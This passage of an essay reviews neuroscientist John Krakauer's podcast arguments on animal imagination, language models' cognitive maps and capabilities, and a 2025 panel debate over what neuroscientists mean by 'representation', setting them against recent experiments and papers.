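The goal was always visible, however, and the rats got constant feedback. Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) removed both aids in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*. They rewarded six rats for producing the hippocampal activity that represents the far end of one maze arm, which the rats couldn't see from where they sat. This activity became about twice as common as in sessions that rewarded head turns. It usually jumped to the distant place without passing through the places between.

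So rats have some control over brain activity that represents places other than where they are. It is harder to say whether they imagine those places, because both experiments rewarded the brain activity itself. A rat might learn to produce a rewarded pattern without using it to think about anything. Lai and colleagues call the ability a building block of imagining scenarios, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

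An experiment on monkeys is more damaging to Krakauer's claim about model-based learning. For *Mental navigation in the primate entorhinal cortex* (2024), Neupane, Fiete and Jazayeri taught two monkeys a fixed row of six pictures. On each trial the monkey saw a starting picture and a target, and had to hold a joystick in the correct direction for long enough to get from one to the other without seeing the pictures in between. Neighboring pictures were 0.65 seconds apart, so reaching a target three places to the right meant holding the joystick for 1.95 seconds.

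The monkeys practiced 15 of the 30 possible combinations and did well on the other 15 from the first session. They should have needed more training on those if they had memorized a separate answer for each combination. More than a third of the neurons recorded in the relevant area fired in a rhythm that matched the spacing of the unseen pictures.

This is hard to explain unless the monkeys had stored some structure that they could use to produce new answers. Krakauer could still say that they didn't picture the row, and his more careful remarks about rats already allow for knowledge of structure without imagination. But in that case, his flat denial that animals use models was too strong.

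The evidence closest to imagination comes from Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with printed symbols. *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers pretended to pour juice between empty containers and asked Kanzi where it was. He usually identified the right place. He also chose real juice over pretend juice almost eight times in ten, according to Science News Explores' *A bonobo’s imaginary tea party hints that apes can pretend*, so he wasn't simply mistaking the pretend juice for real juice. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* reports that he was correct on 68.9 percent of trials with a pretend grape.

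Keeping track of imaginary juice falls far short of mentally touring a home, but it does require an animal to keep an imagined situation separate from the real one, which is part of what Krakauer thought only humans had shown they could do. The main weakness is that Kanzi was one animal with an extraordinary upbringing among humans. He died in March 2025, as Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) notes, so researchers will have to look for the ability in other apes. For now, Krakauer can still say that nobody has shown another species doing what a person does when furnishing a living room, but "not a shred" no longer seems right.

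### Archaeology on human thought

Krakauer enjoyed the irony that, after so much effort to find the roots of intelligence in worms and amoebas, the most impressive AI had come from human writing. He described language models as doing "archaeology on vast quantities of human thought". That describes the source of their training material well, but leaves open what they can do with it.

Krakauer also expects cognitive science, careful analysis of tasks and the programming of computers to teach more about cognition than circuit studies of simple animals will. This extends the argument of his 2017 behavior paper. Middlebrooks asked whether the argument still holds for someone who wants to know how the brain produces cognition. Krakauer said that depends on whether an explanation needs the biological details, and gave his brother's example of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose truth has nothing to do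 with the state of Andrew Wiles's brain when he proved it. But Middlebrooks's question was closer to how Wiles found the proof, which the theorem's truth doesn't explain.

Krakauer based his view of what the models could do in 2024 on navigation tests by Ida Momennejad, a cognitive scientist at Microsoft Research, and summed up the results as "they suck". *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) describes the tests and thanks Krakauer in its acknowledgments. The researchers adapted experiments on people into written puzzles, including the one about the lobby with the $10 and $50 rooms. They gave eight models problems based on six layouts, from a simple line to clusters of rooms with few connections between the clusters. They also varied whether the items were rooms, people or objects, and ran each problem 30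 times on the OpenAI models.

GPT-4 averaged 0.99 out of 1 on paths of one step but only 0.55 on paths of three. When it had to find the shortest path into a neighboring cluster, it failed all 30 times at the least random setting and succeeded at most 10 percent of the time at the others. It invented doors, went in circles or took long detours, even though the models could correctly list which rooms were connected. Momennejad and colleagues suggested that the models didn't understand the layout as a whole.

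That was a reasonable view of the models of 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, attributes the failures to the leading models of that time, but reports that many problems with combining vision and language persist.

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) add direct evidence about what happens inside a model. They gave 11 openly available models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships the text didn't state. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

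The researchers then spliced together internal states from different prompts. When they replaced the state for Beth with the state for Eve from another family, the model treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It had apparently stored the shape of the family separately from the names. In most cases it kept each stated link and combined the links only when asked a question. By editing a few stored values, they could make a model say both that Beth is Alice's daughter and that Beth's mother is Daisy.

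Qin and colleagues compare this to model-based planning. The families in their study had only three members, so they didn't repeat the test that GPT-4 failed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models lack any usable map of relationships. It also supports Krakauer's view that AI can teach us about cognition, since nobody can yet copy and replace states in a human brain this precisely.

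Krakauer uses his Pac-Man example to warn that similar scores needn't mean similar thinking. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) adapted three tests that psychologists use on people, including one in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. The models did well on text versions but worse when the tests used images or were more complex. They also failed at different parts of the tasks than people did.

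### Would general AI need consciousness?

Near the end of the interview, Krakauer turned to general AI, meaning a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. He called himself a skeptic, but said it would take "a strange extremist" to rule it out. He gave no date and did not discuss the risks of AI. His only prediction of catastrophe, that humans will probably engineer their own extinction, came in a discussion of human cognition and the planet.

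Krakauer's view of functionalism depends on the kind of thinking. For System 1, which is fast and automatic, he thinks the right organization may be enough to produce it, whatever the system is made of. He expects general AI to require System 2, which is slow and deliberate. System 2 may require consciousness, and consciousness, like pain, may require biological tissue. He offered this argument as a guess and hedged nearly every step. Middlebrooks said he was moving toward the same view.

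Krakauer added that an AI would have to care. He asked what he and Middlebrooks were trying to maximize by talking, and couldn't name anything. He suspected that people can pursue such open-ended activities because they have drives, which machines lack.

Mathematical work from 2026 casts doubt on this chain of reasoning. In October Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in computer science, was that every method must take time that grows exponentially with n. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes the conjecture. One of Anthropic's internal Claude models found the core of the algorithm with no human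 input. OpenAI released its own AI-made refutation the same month, with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

This algorithm was not in existing human writing, so no one could have found it there. The model surely drew on human mathematics, as every mathematician does. "Archaeology" is now an inadequate description of what language models can produce.

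Finding such an algorithm also looks like a clear case of slow, deliberate thinking. If it is, either the model is conscious, which the proof gives no reason to believe, or some System 2 work doesn't require consciousness. Krakauer could reply that the machine solved the problem differently from a person, and that human reasoning may still depend on consciousness. His Pac-Man argument supports that reply, but it also weakens his prediction about AI, because a machine that can get the same results in a different way doesn't need to reason as people do.

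His point about caring is less affected. A proof either works or doesn't, which gives a model a definite target that a conversation lacks.

Krakauer had already prepared a different objection, based on a distinction between capability and intelligence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) call a calculator capable, but define intelligence as doing more with less by finding a few compact ideas and reusing them by analogy. They describe a gifted mathematician as an analogy-maker who is usually poor at calculating. They see little reason to expect such analogy-making from language models, which in their view show "emergent capability" at best.

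The 3-SAT result can't settle this, because a correct algorithm doesn't show how economically the model found it. But if intelligence is defined by economy, the dispute matters less in practice, since a system could transform mathematics and still not count as intelligent. Krakauer and colleagues also ask for evidence of compact internal structures that a model uses to solve problems, and the family maps are at least a small example.

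In April 2026, some months before the 3-SAT proof, Krakauer told The Jim Rutt Show that he and the philosopher Raphaël Millière had asked Claude to interpret some of their data while working on a paper about the cognitive failings of language models. He called its suggestions "unbelievably impressive". He said that AI might become a better sparring partner than human colleagues in probably less than a year, at least in some fields, and that he felt "a certain vertigo". If it came up with better ideas and experiments than his own, he might do something else. Although he now thought the models much more capable, his doubts about what they are had hardly changed, and he still thought that some forms of intelligence may require consciousness.

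### The argument against cortical reorganization

The interview also covered *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), which Krakauer wrote with Tamar Makin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge. Makin and Krakauer reread the classic studies and concluded that after blindness, amputation or a stroke, brain regions strengthen abilities they already had, whereas many scientists believe the regions can take on entirely new functions. For example, when children lose the left hemisphere early in life, language can develop in the matching areas on the right, which have some capacity for it in healthy adults too.

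Middlebrooks objected that an explanation can account for the data without being true, and that perhaps nobody has seen a dramatic enough case. Krakauer challenged him to find a counterexample in the paper. Elizabeth Saccone, Mengyu Tian and Marina Bedny defend the opposing view in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* (2024). They point out that visual areas in people born blind respond to the grammar of sentences, which is close to what Krakauer said would be "really weird".

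## The 2025 panel: what neuroscientists mean by representation

Krakauer's 2024 argument for a separate psychology of human thought relied on mental representations, meaning things a person can hold in mind and operate on, such as an imagined map or shape. Neuroscientists often talk about representations too, but they usually mean brain activity that carries information about a stimulus. In June 2025, Krakauer joined a panel on Brain Inspired and argued that these are different things, and that using one word for both makes neuroscience look closer to explaining thought than it is.

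The panel episode is BI 213, Middlebrooks's *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (2025). Krakauer appeared with the philosophers Luis Favela, Edouard Machery and Frances Egan, and with Rosa Cao, the neuroscientist turned philosopher whose argument about vision models he had praised in 2020. All five had already debated the subject in print, starting with a survey by Favela and Machery.

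### The survey

For *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails, advertised online and received 736 completed questionnaires. They analyzed the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

Participants read about four made-up brain studies. In a typical one, researchers showed people pictures of faces and houses and recorded from the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces. On a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"), participants then rated six descriptions of the activity: that it responds to the faces, processes them, carries information about them, represents them, identifies them, or is about them.

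Each study tested something that might affect whether brain activity counts as a representation:

- Some participants read about a single neuron and others about the whole area. This made very little difference to their answers.
- The area responded either to faces alone or to houses as well. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when it responded only to faces. Among neuroscientists the difference was not significant (p = 0.059).
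- Some participants learned only that the activity went along with faces, while others learned that a wider network used it. This had no detectable effect on "represents".
- In the last study, the face area responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation, or any other kind of error.

On average, the scientists neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented the faces. Their answers clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. They were more comfortable saying that the activity responded to faces or carried information about them. Yet an overwhelming majority in all three fields answered yes to the question "Does cognition involve representations?"

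*The Untenable Status Quo* (Favela and Machery, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, called this usage "unclear and confused". The published version mostly calls the concept imprecise, but on the podcast Favela and Machery went back to the stronger words and explained them. By "unclear" they mean that scientists who call something a representation commit themselves to very little about its size, causes or function. By "confused" they mean that scientists use the same word for natural signs, such as smoke, which can't misrepresent a fire, and for things like maps, which can misrepresent a city. Scientists who won't say that the brain misrepresented a house seem to be treating the brain's activity as a natural sign.

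The evidence for "unclear" is better than the evidence for "confused". A reader of Favela and Machery's *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”* (2024) suggested that scientists may want to know more about what a brain area is doing before saying it has made a mistake, and the reply conceded that the data can't exclude this. Another reader, Inman Harvey, pointed out a problem with the yes-or-no question, which is that people may answer yes for different reasons. One may think representations explain thinking, and another that a theory of thinking has to explain representations. Krakauer firmly holds the second view.

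Favela and Machery discuss three things scientists could do about the word. They could reform it by agreeing on a more precise meaning. They could drop it, as chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released. Or they could accept the vagueness and ask what it is good for. The third option was not in the 2023 paper, but Machery now favors it. He and Favela compare "representation" to "gene". Favela told the panel that this loose word may help different kinds of biologists talk to each other. Machery has become skeptical of reform because scientists tend to ignore or change the definitions philosophers offer. Cao mentioned temperature, which scientists did make precise, but Machery pointed out that this took hundreds of years.

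In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) objects that a concept can have a legitimate role in science without sorting brain activity into representations and everything else. This is a good answer to Favela, who wants to drop the word "representation", but a weaker one to the 2023 survey paper, which took no position on whether to drop the word or reform it.

### Krakauer's case

Krakauer told the panel that he found the whole discussion "startlingly irritating". He said that anyone who spent a week with him on a neurology ward would never doubt mental representations again. People dread Alzheimer's disease, he argued, because it takes away the abilities that depend on these representations. He has also seen patients lose the ability to represent shapes while their language remained intact.

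He traces the other use of the word to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who studied how neurons in the visual cortex respond to features such as edges. Neuroscientists came to say that a neuron "represents" an edge when its activity reliably accompanies one. Krakauer doesn't dispute such findings, but he objects that using the same word for an edge detector and an architect's mental image of a cathedral can make the first look like a step toward explaining the second. He also doubts a more ambitious proposal, that patterns of neural activity mirror the structure of what they stand for, as a map does. He expects a neural account of mental representation one day, but thinks nobody yet knows what it will look like.

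Krakauer offered the stretch reflex as evidence that the word "representation" spreads by association. Physiologists rarely say that a muscle spindle "represents" the position of a limb. A researcher who finds the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, during a task that involves thinking, is much more likely to use the word. Machery called this a plausible prediction and suggested testing it on the text of published papers.

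Such a test could also settle what the survey shows. Egan and Krakauer think that neuroscientists mostly mean "carries information" when they say "represents". Machery answered that participants rated the two descriptions differently, so they can't mean the same thing by them. Krakauer replied that people notice the distinction when they fill in a questionnaire but forget it at work. He quoted an unnamed paper that describes neurons as representing "the formation of decisions". His reply is plausible, since every participant rated all six descriptions together, but a few quotations can't show how often neuroscientists forget the distinction.

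### Should neuroscientists keep the word?

Cao said she agreed with almost everything in Krakauer's case except the ban. Neuroscientists come from different backgrounds, and in computer science any activity inside a deep network counts as a representation. She would let each group keep its own usage, as long as nobody shifts between meanings or presents a hoped-for explanation as one we already have. Krakauer answered that people already shift between meanings. Students tell him they are confused, and he thought the podcast itself was proof of the confusion.

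But Cao has the same worry. She said some philosophers read that the brain contains neural representations and conclude that science has confirmed mental ones. So she and Krakauer mainly disagree about whether scientists can keep the meanings apart without changing the word. Before the panel, both had signed a group essay in The Transmitter, *What are we talking about?*, which proposes a catalog of meanings. These range from any correlation between neural activity and a task to a state with flexible, abstract content that the brain can activate when the original cause is absent. By the end of the episode, Krakauer said he would never police the word, which is close to Cao's position.

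Egan thinks talk of representation is often a useful gloss on a complicated causal story. When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, a lot happens between light reaching the frog's eye and its tongue shooting out. Saying that one structure represents the fly picks out the part that matters for explaining how frogs catch prey. It also lets researchers call the result a success or a mistake, which connects the mechanism to the ability they set out to explain. She added that it helps them justify their grant proposals. Scientists who study digestion don't need such talk, because nobody expects the stomach to behave rationally.

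Krakauer largely accepted this as an account of why neuroscientists talk the way they do. But Egan also applies it to people. If she draws an oryx, the drawing is a public representation, and we describe what went on in her head by borrowing terms from drawings and sentences. Krakauer thinks there is literally a representation in her head, because a person can change an imagined shape much as they can change a drawing on paper.

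Krakauer's clinical evidence doesn't show whether his view or Egan's is right. If a brain injury removes the ability to represent shapes, then the ability is real and depends on the damaged tissue. But it could still work without any inner object that resembles a drawing. Egan accepted everything Krakauer said about patients and kept her own view of what "representation" describes.

Machery defended vagueness. He thinks ideas often move between sciences because people use a word loosely, and that the progress is worth some mistakes. In his published commentary, *Where did real representations go?*, Krakauer calls this vagueness "a sad fate" for such a deep and important concept. On the panel he added that it leads to serious confusion about how to connect neuroscience with psychology. Neither gave the most helpful kind of example, which for Machery would be a discovery that the loose use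 of "representation" had made possible, and for Krakauer an experiment that it had ruined.

Favela wants to drop the word "representation" altogether. If it can mean this or that, he asked, why not just say this or that? Krakauer would agree about neurons, but he wants to keep the word for the human ability, which he thinks gets far less credit than language for what people can do.

Machery pointed out that the panel was an unusual sample, because everyone on it doubted that there is an easy route from neural representations to psychology. Many philosophers and neuroscientists think there is one.

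### Closed documents and buried maps

Krakauer said in the episode that a computer contains no Word document until somebody opens it. He meant that the machine stores information, which becomes a representation only when a program turns it into something a person can read and use. He thinks neuroscientists who look for a thought in neural data make a mistake similar to looking for the document in the stored information. In his view, they should ask how the brain turns stored information into something a person can think with.

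"There's definitely a document in your computer," Cao replied. She argued that a stored item counts as a representation, even when it is not in use, if the system has a reliable way of retrieving it. She said this was very different from unstructured information that the system could never use. Machery said that if he buried a map of Paris in his garden and nobody ever looked at it again, it would still be a map of Paris.

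Krakauer conceded the point about the map. He described drawing someone a route from his apartment in Lisbon to a café and getting distracted halfway. The half on paper stays a representation, he said, because its format is fixed. The undrawn half was map-like while he was about to draw it, but once his attention moves elsewhere, he has only stored information from which he could produce it again. Cao asked whether this meant memories are not representations when nobody is recalling them, and Krakauer said yes. When Middlebrooks pressed him, he defined a representation as "a conscious, overt moment of use".

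The buried map doesn't fit that definition, since nobody is conscious of it or using it. Krakauer's answer about Lisbon depends instead on format. The map preserves the layout of the streets, and he believes that a stored memory doesn't. Experiments could test that claim about how brains store things. It may well be right, because people seem to rebuild memories partly as they recall them. But the Word document is then a poor example, since a closed file contains everything the program needs to produce the same page every time.

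Later in the episode Machery objected that most of psychology deals with representations that people aren't aware of. For example, readers turn letters into sounds without noticing the steps. Krakauer answered that he had "no problem with there being unconscious representations". He was writing a paper with the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn on the language of thought, the idea that thinking uses sentence-like structures, and he said these structures can be implicit. He also mentioned blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see. He said a representation should have properties that it keeps whether or not it is conscious.

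This contradicts the earlier definition. The easiest way to reconcile the two is to read "a conscious, overt moment of use" as describing one kind of representation, the deliberate kind involved in planning a route or designing a building. This reading fits Krakauer's abstract for a debate at the University of Pittsburgh, in which he treats "overt representations" as what comprehension works on and says there is no theory of them yet.

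If some representations are unconscious, Krakauer needs another way to distinguish them from neural activity that merely carries information. He began to do this by contrasting them with implicit policies, which are rules for what to do in a given situation, but he didn't say how an experimenter would tell the two apart. According to the abstract, most intelligent behavior needs no representations, and an arctic fox doesn't worry about what ice is. This is more plausible if "representation" means conscious reflection than if it includes the unconscious perception he allowed on the panel.

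### What would be left for neuroscience?

Favela said he still couldn't tell what a neuroscientist is supposed to do on Krakauer's view, and that perhaps everyone should become a psychologist. Krakauer replied that nobody asked Sherrington to explain the stretch reflex with particle physics. He said each science has its own basic terms, for the reasons he and his brother had discussed when talking about emergence.

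Neuroscience still has a role under this view. Krakauer wants researchers to gather evidence at every level ("send out all your hounds"). Neural data can favor one psychological theory over another, or show that a theory needs changing, but the improved theory will still be in psychological terms. He asked whether, in twenty years, people will explain thinking in sentences about neurons, as they now explain the stretch reflex.

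Favela asked whether psychology can correct neuroscience in return. Krakauer gave the example of temporal difference learning, a mathematical theory in which a learner adjusts its predictions according to how wrong they were. Researchers had the theory before they recognized the same pattern in recordings of neurons. Middlebrooks didn't see how this had changed the basic terms of neuroscience. The example also counts against Krakauer's prediction, because scientists now routinely explain learning from reward in sentences that mention both dopamine neurons and prediction errors. Krakauer could answer that this kind of learning isn't higher cognition.

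Cao proposed looking for neural changes that make a specific difference to what someone can think or do, which is stronger evidence than correlation. Krakauer said that neurologists already know which strokes cause which kinds of aphasia, the loss of language, but that this tells them little about how language works. Cao answered that more precise interventions would tell them more, which is a fair reply because a stroke is a very crude intervention.

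Middlebrooks suggested that the shapes traced by the activity of many neurons are closer to an explanation than single cells are. Krakauer admires this work but says it leaves out the step that interests him most. He described a recent study by Stefano Fusi and colleagues in which human neural activity took on a particular geometry as people switched between two contexts. An animal might need thousands of trials to develop such a geometry, but people needed about a minute of instruction. He said the study showed the result of people understanding the instruction, but not how they understood it.

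Cao thought this made him sound like philosophers who say consciousness can't be explained physically, even in principle. That comparison is too strong, because he does believe in a future neural account. But he has no example of what a successful account would look like, which makes his prediction about its vocabulary hard to test.

### Mental words for AI

Krakauer said that when people talk about artificial general intelligence, they are really interested in "conscious, overt, representation-rich behavior." In 2024 he had suggested only that general AI might require consciousness. On the panel he made consciousness part of what people mean by the term, which leaves open whether an unconscious machine could do the same intellectual work.

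Favela was concerned about the public and the agencies that fund research. He argued that when engineers say a system is "creative" or "hallucinating", people who don't know these are technical terms will assume it has a mind. He described "hallucinating" as "ridiculous". In his view, AI systems don't think but only find patterns that link inputs to outputs. Middlebrooks said he still dislikes it when people call an artificial unit a neuron.

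The warning about misleading words is reasonable whether or not Favela is right about the systems, but his description of them is harder to defend. In Qin and colleagues' experiments on family relationships, replacing one internal state of a language model changed its answers as a change to the family tree would have. That doesn't show that the model is conscious, but its internal states seem to meet Cao's condition. She said that the different kinds of representation have in common that a larger system uses them.

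Krakauer continued to argue his side in 2026, in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show. According to the episode summary, *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2026), he criticized "double-dipping", or reusing the language of behavior to describe neural data. He also discussed popular pseudo-explanations, such as using dopamine to explain unhappiness and oxytocin to explain love.

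BI 213 appears to be Krakauer's latest episode of Brain Inspired. Favela returned in December 2026 for The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?*, a panel with the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow. They debated whether scientists should describe brain activity as "computation".
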